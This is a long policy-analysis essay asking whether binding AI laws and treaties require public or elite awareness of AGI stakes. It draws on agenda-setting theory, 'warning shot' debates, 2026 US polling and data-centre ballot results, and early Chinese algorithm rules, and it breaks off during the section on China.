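# Do binding AI rules and treaties depend on public and elite awareness of what is at stake with AGI?

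## The claim that AI rules need prior awareness, and the theories behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Those who expect it also expect very large consequences, both good (much faster science and growth) and bad (misuse on a huge scale, or people losing control of the systems). Many people who work on AI policy think governments will not bind the companies building such systems until voters, or at least the officials who write rules, grasp these stakes. "Binding" here means a law, regulation, order or treaty in force that creates legal duties. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models meet this definition, but the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 does not.

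Whether the claim is true affects how people who want AI rules should spend a good deal of money and effort. If it is true, they should mostly be talking to the public and to ministers about AGI, whereas if it is false, they might do better to draft bills and wait. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how attention leads to law, and their theories partly support the claim and partly count against it.

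### The claim as a chain

*Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives perhaps the plainest version of the claim. It argues that people tend not to act on a known risk until some event makes it feel real, as when a routine blood test changed the author's habits almost at once. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes the same gap between knowing and acting in politics. Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most capable models, reports that people basically distrust the AI industry and like the idea of a pause, but that it isn't their top issue.

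Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter can believe that AI might end very badly and still choose a candidate based on rent. Public salience is an issue's salience among voters, and elite salience is its salience among the ministers, officials, legislators and advisers who can make rules. Elite salience can be high while public salience is low.

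The argument is that governments have time for only a few problems, so AI gets on the agenda only if people are aware of what is at stake with AGI. Politicians then need a reason to act, because companies object to binding rules and the costs come now, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Voters who care about the issue give them that reason, and a minister's own alarm might too. A binding rule then becomes possible, though someone still has to write it and find a majority for it. The process can fail at any of these steps.

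People who say that "awareness comes first" can mean at least four different things:

- Awareness is necessary. No binding AI rule appears without it.
- Awareness is sufficient. Once enough voters or leaders understand the stakes, rules follow.
- Awareness is helpful. It raises the odds of a rule, or makes the rule stricter, but rules can come without it.
- Awareness is necessary only for rules aimed at catastrophic risk. Governments can regulate deepfakes or hiring software on the strength of ordinary worries about fraud and discrimination, but nobody will accept the cost of restraining the most capable models without believing that something enormous is at stake.

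One good counterexample would refute either of the first two versions. A binding rule adopted while nobody was thinking about AGI would show that awareness isn't necessary, and a country with widespread alarm but no law would show that it isn't sufficient. The "helpful" version is much harder to test because it requires a guess about what would have happened without that awareness. Most people would probably settle on the version about catastrophic risk if pressed, but its defenders can always dismiss a counterexample by saying the rule was not *really* about catastrophe. The fair way to prevent this is to check whether the rule's text names harms such as mass casualties or loss of control.

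The necessity version is trivially true if any elite awareness of AI counts, because someone in government has to notice AI before regulating it. To be informative, the claim has to be about awareness of what is at stake with AGI in particular.

### Four accounts of how attention becomes law

John Kingdon's theory is the most widely used. Kingdon interviewed people in American health and transport policy and published the results in 1984. His theory grew out of the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes that model as one in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's version has three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, usually for years.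 The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government.

A law becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window, but most windows close before anyone uses them. The streams move at different speeds, since attention shifts suddenly while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe how specialists "soften" an idea until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to colleagues, the public and elected politicians. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then look for a problem to attach the finished idea to.

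Cairney and Zahariadis also point out that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. A minister who doesn't know what to do about loss of control has good reason to talk about something else. This complicates the chain above, because the proposal would come first and help produce the awareness.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe policy windows as often fleeting. But Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining radical policy change*, studied British climate and energy policy from 2006 to 2010 and concluded that windows can stay open far longer than the theory suggests.

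Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about the public. In a 1972 article on the environmental movement, he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, only experts care about a problem. Second, an event alarms the public, and people become confident that the problem can be solved. Third, they learn what solving it would cost and who would have to pay. Fourth, interest declines. Fifth, the issue enters a long period in which it attracts attention only occasionally. Downs still thought the alarm did some good, because agencies and programmes set up near its peak usually outlast it.

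Baumgartner and Jones took a longer view in their theory of punctuated equilibrium. Most policy changes very little most of the time. A small circle of officials, firms and specialists manages it, and everyone else accepts their picture of the issue as technical and well handled. Occasionally that picture changes, and other committees, courts or states claim a share of the issue, which draws in still more people. The old circle loses control, and policy jumps to a new arrangement that then becomes stable. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* stresses that the same institutions produce both the stability and the jumps, so a decade without much change is poor evidence that policy cannot change. A jump can also start below the national level. In American tobacco policy, Baumgartner and Jones trace most of the action to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

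Thomas Birkland studied the sudden events that open policy windows. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. This is why air crashes lead to rule changes more readily than car crashes, which kill more people in total but only a few at a time. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland thinks such events favour people who want change because greater attention brings more criticism of current policy, its defenders have less time to present their version of events, and more groups mobilise.

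Birkland later backed away from the idea that focusing events automatically lead to change. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues that an event may not even make the causes of a problem clearer. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Congress passed harsher penalties and funding for school security because those were things it could do. The law that follows an AI disaster might likewise depend as much on what the legislature has the power to do as on what the AI did.

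The four accounts differ in what they imply about when rules come and whether they last.

| Account | When a binding rule should come | Whether it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams and windows | During a window, and only if a worked-out proposal is already there | Little guidance; a change of government can open a window for repeal too |
| Downs's issue-attention cycle | Near the peak of alarm, before the costs sink in | Interest fades, but new agencies and programmes often survive |
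| Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium | In a jump after a long stall, once new institutions take up the issue | For a long time, as the new normal |
| Birkland's focusing events | Mostly within about two years of a shock, if at all | No firm prediction; the effect may vanish quickly or play out over years |

### Quiet politics and wider conflicts

While these writers mostly ask what happens when people start paying attention to an issue, Pepper Culpepper asked what happens when they don't. Culpepper's 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, dealt largely with the rules on who controls companies, which matter greatly to managers and hardly at all to voters. According to the summary in *Quiet politics* (2011), business leaders have very effective tools on such issues. They have the expertise, they sit on the committees, and politicians have no angry voters to fear. *Quiet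 Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's own summary, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Mark A. Smith's work on the US Chamber of Commerce supports the same conclusion. According to American Affairs, Smith looked at well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber had taken a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion supported it. The issues that unite business tend to be the ones voters notice.

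This is the best support that political science gives to the awareness claim, but it supports a narrower claim. Governments often make binding rules on issues that get little attention, and Culpepper predicts that these rules will be ones that organised business can accept. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that quiet institutions routinely settle disputes between firms, and that powerful Danish unions benefit from them too. So if the big AI developers disagree among themselves about a rule, or some of them want it, it could pass even if very few people are paying attention.

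Public attention doesn't always favour regulators either, because companies have learned to campaign in public and sometimes win. Swiss business associations united against a proposed inheritance tax and argued that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press picked up the argument, which helped turn opinion against the tax. But Swiss voters overruled business on immigration and executive pay.

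E. E. Schattschneider described the general problem in an address published as *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He argued that the outcome of a fight depends on who gets drawn into it. When a third person joins a fight between two others, the fight changes whatever he does. The side that is losing in private therefore wants a bigger fight, and the side that is winning wants to keep it small. But the losing side can't choose who joins. Telling the whole country about AGI brings in worried parents, but also investors, defence officials and people who think the technology will make them rich.

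Schattschneider thought the worst danger to any cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away its audience, and he named nationalism as the strongest conflict of the age. A politician who answers a call for AI rules by talking about the race with China is changing the subject in this way, without disputing the risk. This counter-framing is a problem for the awareness claim because it works best on people who take AGI seriously. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI will decide which country dominates the century may conclude that their country should build it first.

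### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a legislature passes a strict AI law at the height of a scare. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the law to last, because new agencies and experts now have a stake in it. Downs would expect the agency to survive but the public to lose interest. If Culpepper is also right, the work of writing standards, guidance and deadlines would then return to settings where companies have strong influence, and the law could remain on the books while losing most of its force. To tell which forecast is right, researchers would need to examine both the law's text and its enforcement a few years later.

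The writers also disagree about sequence. In the chain, awareness comes before proposals, while Kingdon allows any order. If attention depends on having a solution ready, a campaign that raises the alarm without a bill may lose even the attention it wins.

The theories also differ on whom public attention helps or hurts. Culpepper expects it to hurt organised business, on average. Schattschneider expects it to shift the balance but does not predict which way. Birkland adds the possibility of a stalemate. Some vagueness about what an event means leaves room for compromise, and if the event makes the issue too clear, defenders of the status quo may resist change more strongly. He suggests that American mass shootings may be an example.

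The theories can still be useful for AI, but they were mostly built on the domestic politics of rich democracies, and the chain from awareness to rules also has to work in China and between governments. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications of Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and attribute its reach partly to the flexibility of the metaphor. That flexibility makes the framework a good checklist of what to look for, but a poor way to predict what will happen.

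### Waiting for a warning shot

People in AI safety have their own version of the focusing event, the "warning shot", which is an event, often a smaller disaster, that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act. Some of them more or less count on one. If lack of awareness is what holds rules back and persuasion is slow, a shock may seem like a faster way to raise awareness.

The main reply is that a shock helps only people who have already prepared their proposals. Birkland's account of the USA Patriot Act is the best evidence for this. The Act was the most immediate legislative result of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many if not most of its provisions had been on the wish lists of the American right for years. Congress passed it long before there was an official account of what went wrong, since the commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year after them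 and reported in 2004. Similarly, most of the aviation security measures that came up after the attacks were already familiar to specialists.

Elmore makes a related argument, but focuses on preparing the audience. In Elmore's view, a warning shot works when people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Reports come in hospital by hospital. One report attributes the deaths to a power cut, another to a firmware update, and somebody suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story.

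That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin: an invented case, Elmore's own strong reaction to ChatGPT, and some examples about which experts disagree. The Patriot Act is also weak evidence against it, because its sponsors had a text ready and the law did not need a public education campaign about its contents. Prepared voters and prepared bills probably matter at different stages. Voters who understand what happened can keep the event linked to AI, and a bill already drafted lets a legislature act before the opportunity passes.

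A 2026 post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, sets out eight conditions for a shock to work. The event has to be likely, come early enough, provoke a gut reaction, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must blame AI for it and respond with hostility to further AI development, and a policy response has to be ready with well-placed advocates. Damage alone is not enough. According to the post, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have since done little to prepare for another pandemic. Technical seriousness also matters little. A ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 damaged nothing physical but caused fuel shortages, and it made a far bigger impression than the 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.

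The condition about hostility may be the hardest to meet. After a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, governments may well want *more* AI, for defence or for vaccines. The post concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. Its bar for "adequate" is high because it was written by people who want a halt to advances in general AI capabilities. A law on screening orders for synthetic DNA, passed after an AI-assisted outbreak, would fall short of that bar but would still be a binding rule. The list also rests on judgement about scenarios, and a comparison of past disasters that did and did not lead to law would make it more convincing.

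Not everyone who replied to Elmore agreed that strategy should be the same with or without a shock. One commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* preferred to talk of "windows of opportunity" and to prepare for them by keeping binders of policy proposals ready, saving some credibility and building relationships. Elmore answered that this was compatible with the post, as long as somebody kept up the slow work of persuasion. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* also says that warning shots may come and that using them requires preparing now, and *Preparing for a warning shot* complains that almost nobody is working on how to prepare for one.

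### Why "rules followed attention" proves little

Baumgartner and Jones found that the closed circle which had promoted American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, and that the civilian programme was effectively dead by then. The industry's decline is popularly blamed on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. People disagreed at the time about what the accident meant, and defenders of the industry presented it as a success because the backup systems had worked.

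The same mistake is easy to make with AI. When a law follows a surge of news coverage, the coverage may have produced the law, or the bill may have produced the coverage, because journalists write about bills. Or a striking new model may have alarmed the public and civil servants separately, and the civil servants would have acted even without public concern. There is also a selection problem. Most policy windows close unused, so anyone who starts from the laws that passed and looks back for a burst of attention will nearly always find one, and will miss the bursts that led nowhere. Birkland acknowledges that his own theory also works backwards, because nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects have shown up.

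*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines what American officials had in mind while they were forming their AI agenda. Schiff read 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the federal government had collected on its AI website, and labelled each paragraph by the problems, solutions, events and people it mentioned. Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in the documents were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, AI victories at games, adoption by industry and moves by rival states. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and 13 mentioned public opinion as a factor of interest. The widely reported warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

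So in those years much federal work on AI went ahead with little visible reference to voters or to AGI stakes. That is evidence against the idea that public alarm drives everything. It is weaker evidence about binding rules, since most of the documents were reports, strategies and requests for information. Schiff also coded them alone. They come mainly from the executive branch, so a scandal that moved members of Congress might not show up in them.

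Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give incidents a much larger role. They write that high-profile cases of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance have driven policy shifts. Their examples are an American law on AI in job interviews, California's law requiring bots to identify themselves, and the pushback against a British visa algorithm. Schiff cites their view but thinks the influence was limited. Both could be right, since scandals may well influence a state legislature or a single ministry without changing national strategy. But Schiff counted mentions, while Stix and Maas list their examples in passing, and neither method shows that a rule would not exist without the attention.

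Tracing a rule through its drafts gives better evidence. If the key clauses were there before the public noticed and stayed the same afterwards, public attention can't explain their content, though it may explain why they passed. The case for a causal role is much stronger if a clause was added or tightened straight after an event and the people who put it in said why. Cases where no rule passed matter just as much, particularly if alarm was high.

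### Four questions for any AI rule

Voters, ministers, legislators and technical experts can all be alarmed at different times, and a few of them are enough to make some kinds of rule. Elite awareness mattered most in a case that Stix and Maas recount. A community of scientists opposed to missile defences persuaded key American officials and kept up links with Soviet colleagues, which helped to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

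A government can pass an AI rule because it fears losing control of AGI, or because it fears deepfakes, job losses, dissent or a foreign army. Only attention to the stakes of AGI counts in favour of the claim as its supporters usually mean it. Other concerns may still matter a great deal to the weaker claim that awareness helps but isn't required, since a rule passed for one reason can sometimes serve another.

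The effect of attention depends on when in the rulemaking process it comes. It may put an issue on the agenda, change the draft, supply the last votes, or protect a law from repeal. It may also come late and mobilize opponents as well. A single poll taken in the year of adoption can't show which of these happened.

The last question is whether the outcome was binding and whether it lasted. A declaration, a voluntary commitment or a new institute without regulatory powers may be worth having, but it doesn't create legal duties for developers. Whether a rule lasted is harder to judge, but a fair test is whether its duties still apply, and someone still enforces them, after public interest has fallen and the officials who made the rule have left office.

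## How much attention AI gets from voters and officials

Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but hardly any of them base their vote on it. To measure how much AI matters to people, pollsters have to make them choose between it and other things they care about, and AI then appears much less important than it does in ordinary opinion questions.

### Worried voters with other priorities

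Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument, an American online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct and which two issues mattered most to them. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought extinction likely, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

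That leaves about 2 per cent of the sample who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. So roughly two thirds of the people who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had some other reason, such as jobs. These groups are small, as the 6 per cent who ranked AI highly are only about 180 people.

People who put rent and healthcare first may still care about AI a good deal, or may doubt that any politician can do much about it, so "don't care" is too strong. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans in 2022.

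*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* is an early 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. It ranks AI 29th out of 39 issues, although AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any of the others.

Far more voters express concern about AI when survey questions don't force them to rank it against other issues. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos ran a six-day survey that ended on 5 October 2026, a month before the midterm elections. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that fewer saw a threat to workers in foreign competition (74 per cent), big companies (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). It also reports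 that 62 per cent feared AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 57 per cent thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be.

An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found much the same. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults held that view, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. If those answers are sincere, the race with China is a weaker argument among voters than in Washington.

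The most striking support for binding rules comes from a group that campaigns for them. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
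| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |

Forced choices are a better test of opinion than asking people whether they favour safety. But the respondents came from an opt-in web panel, and the institute wrote both sides of each choice. Its "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, whereas an opponent of new rules would probably have mentioned medicine or jobs. On a separate question, 86 per cent favoured a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the wording included no drawback, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. These results are good evidence that a politician who voted for safety standards would face little public anger, but they don't show that one who voted against them would lose votes.

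Blue Rose's deck also shows how much poll answers depend on wording. When the firm asked about AI's long-term effect on society, 18 per cent were optimistic, but when it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 per cent were. Elsewhere, 52 per cent worried that they or a relative would lose a job within a year, and 56 per cent worried that this would happen *because of AI*. The second group should be smaller, since AI is only one possible cause of losing a job. Apparently, mentioning AI in the question makes some people more anxious.

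### Attention since ChatGPT

Legislators have talked about AI much more since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21 per cent. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016. The rise began years before ChatGPT, though from a very low level, and the 2024 total still averages only about 25 mentions per country.

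More discussion of AI did not always lead to more regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes legislative activity as still growing at every level. Yet US federal policy shifted towards deregulation, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

Public unease about AI also grew between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats several questions from the university's 2025 poll. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose less, from 69 to 74 per cent. But people were no more likely to say that AI was affecting their day-to-day lives, which fits Jain's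 view that for most voters the danger is still theoretical.

The trend is less negative elsewhere. In international surveys reported by Stanford HAI, the share of people who thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share who said these products made them nervous reached 52 per cent.

The best data on 2026 come from a University of Pennsylvania survey, because its two waves questioned mostly the same people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes the first wave, which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. The second wave surveyed 1,320 adults from mid-June to mid-July, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two waves.

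| Share of American adults who | Feb.–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| expected AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the last change is too large for sampling error to easily explain. In April, between the two waves, the AI company Anthropic had restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. This may have affected officials, but it had no visible effect on how much the general public had heard about AI or how strongly people wanted regulation. Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, rose by 12 points over the same four months.

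### The November 2026 vote

The midterm elections of 3 November tested whether general worry about AI and dislike of data centres would affect how people voted. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people afterwards what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mills gives no sample size or question wording, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

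Other polls had similar results. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, let 3,000 midterm voters pick five issues each. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, report that 60 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living and 39 per cent picked jobs and the economy. AI was not among the leading issues they list.

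On the same day, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favoured data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. By mid-November, it had won 46 of the year's 47 contests, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

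The two results differ because they come from different kinds of choice. A voter choosing a member of Congress weighs AI against grocery prices, immigration and everything else, and those other issues matter more. On a ballot measure, the only question is whether to allow the data centre, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Some people still have to care enough to get the question onto the ballot, but not many are needed. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents submitted 425 signatures for each of two referendums on data centre financing. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that 31 of the 38 measures scheduled by September came from citizens' petitions.

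The 40 victories in 41 contests are not a national average, because most of the contests took place where opponents had already organised, and more than half of those on Byrne's list were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 victories were on advisory questions with no legal force, but 25 of the measures that voters approved created legally binding restrictions or requirements. These passed while AI barely affected which candidates people chose. Each measure applies only to construction in one town or county, so a company can build somewhere else, and none of them limits what an AI model may do.

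This split fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics fairly well. Data centres get a lot of attention in the places they affect, and developers lost in almost all of those places. Safety rules for AI models are popular but get little attention, and Congress had still not passed an AI regulation bill by early October.

### Power bills or AGI?

In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65 to 24 per cent. Among opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The poll offered only these three reasons, so it didn't measure how much the danger of the technology, job losses or dislike of the companies mattered.

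The Annenberg waves give better evidence that the causes are mainly local. General attitudes toward AI didn't worsen when opposition jumped, though they should have if fear of AI in general had caused the jump. Heavy users of AI were also nearly as opposed in the summer (60 per cent) as people who hadn't used it in the past month (64 per cent).

The AI Policy Institute found that opposition to local data centres shrinks when AI itself comes with rules. Offered a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Only 38 per cent chose it when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards, with job protections such as retraining. Support for the ban fell by 19 points even though the package did nothing about electricity prices or noise from cooling systems. Because the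 package combined help for workers with protection against extreme risks, it is impossible to tell which part made the difference.

Buchanan's focus groups talked about "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered about surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event, thought the complaints about power and water were reasonable but that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters say that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. This feeling is quite different from a belief that companies may lose control of AGI.

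The votes against data centres mostly reflect concern about bills, land and jobs, along with a general distrust of the technology industry. AI safety campaigners might still gain allies among the opponents, but those allies could leave once their own complaints are settled. For example, a company might satisfy the neighbours by paying for its own power supply and moving the site ten miles, without changing anything about its models.

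AI may also affect elections through worries that polls record as other issues. A voter who fears losing a job to software might well tell a pollster that their concern is "jobs and the economy". Blue Rose argues that people experience AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a rigged system. If so, the 1 per cent figure understates how much AI matters to voters, though the worry it misses is about the economy, not AGI.

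### Does Congress follow the public?

Public attention can produce rules only if officials respond to it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether they do, using data from January 2017 to December 2019. To represent the public, Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI. Schiff also collected 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, and used keyword lists to sort all the tweets and articles into three overlapping frames: innovation (growth and industry), ethics (bias, rights, transparency, safety) and competition (mostly with China).

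Schiff totalled the messages by week and compared the series in pairs using ARIMA, a method that accounts for each series' own trend and momentum, so that one series doesn't appear to drive another just because both are growing. The figures below show how far one group's output rose above its weekly average when another group's output rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if there were no relationship.

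| Possible influence | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* on Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress on public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The 22 per cent amounts to about one and a half extra congressional tweets a week. The gap between 22 and 2 per cent is weaker evidence of one-sided influence than it seems, because both figures describe the same weeks, and a same-week correlation can't show who influenced whom. A handful of tweets from Congress will also vary more in percentage terms than tens of thousands from the public.

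Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, examines which changes came first by predicting each series from the previous two weeks of all three. A burst of public tweeting was followed by more tweets from Congress, but not the reverse. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention. Again, the effect appeared for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

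Schiff concludes that the public can lead Congress on AI, but only when the subject is the economy. It is a little surprising that the public can lead at all, because Barberá and colleagues looked at 100 policy topics in 2019 and found that the general public did not lead Congress. The claim that this happens only with the economy is shakier. The 13 per cent effect missed the significance threshold, but that doesn't show there was no effect. It isn't far from the 20 per cent for innovation, and the study may have had too few congressional tweets to detect it.

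Other limitations matter more when applying the result to AGI. People who used the #AI hashtag in 2018 were probably keener on technology than most voters. The models also leave out sudden events, which might have prompted the public and Congress to discuss AI independently of each other. The data end three years before ChatGPT, and none of the frames isolates loss of control. Tweeting about an issue is also far from legislating on it. The study supports a modest version of the awareness claim, that public discussion makes an issue somewhat more likely to reach the agenda, but it offers little evidence on whether a binding rule follows.

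### What officials believe

There is much less evidence about what officials think of AGI than about what voters think. Counts of how often AI is mentioned in legislatures don't help much, since a speech about deepfakes in schools counts the same as one about human extinction.

Schiff's counts are a bit more informative because they are broken down by subject. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress's AI tweets that raised ethical issues rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share about international competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. So members of Congress seem to have developed these concerns without much prompting from ordinary users, perhaps through experts, journalists or the security agencies. But Schiff's ethics category is so broad that it may have included almost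 nothing about AGI, which was also nearly absent from the federal strategy documents of those years.

By 2026 some prominent political figures were publicly calling for federal action on AI, including the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, who held no office. Their agreement suggests that AI had not yet become a party-line issue. Voters were also less divided by party on AI regulation than on other issues. When the Annenberg researchers asked them whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight areas of policy, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points.

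Trump also pays attention to AI. He regards AI and data centres as vital to keeping the United States competitive, and he has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that this would give China an advantage.

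## Binding rules made before ChatGPT: Chinese content rules and American chip controls

China and the United States both adopted binding rules on AI, or on the chips it runs on, in the fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If AI rules really depend on people grasping what is at stake with AGI, these should not exist, or somebody with power must already have grasped it. (The European Union was also drafting its AI Act in 2021 and 2022, but had not yet adopted it.)

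### What the Chinese rules require

China began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which news story, video or product a user sees next. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft in August 2021 and signed the final rules with three other agencies that December. They took effect in March 2022. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) works backwards from the text of these rules and the next set to the events that prompted each part. It also draws on conversations with advisers who helped draft the rules.

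The rules require companies to spread "positive energy" and to have staff adjust lists of trending topics to match "mainstream value orientations". Users can switch recommendations off. Companies may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and they must protect the pay and rest time of workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. Providers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details in a government registry. The text does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

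The second set covers "deep synthesis", which means using deep learning to generate or edit text, images, sound or video. The CAC and two ministries signed it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and it took effect in January 2023. Providers must put a digital watermark in everything their tools produce, and add a visible label if the content might mislead people. They must also review users' requests and the tools' output, and keep out "fake news". Tools that alter faces, or that might produce content touching on national security or "the nation's image", need a security assessment.

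### Newsfeeds, face swaps and delivery riders

The worry about recommendation algorithms dates from December 2016, when Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said in an interview that the company's news app, Toutiao, didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't push values on its users. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more, and in September 2017 it attacked such apps on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The app did have problems with vulgar content and dubious medical advertising, but Sheehan thinks the main reason was control of the news, because Toutiao let software choose stories and the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that choice.

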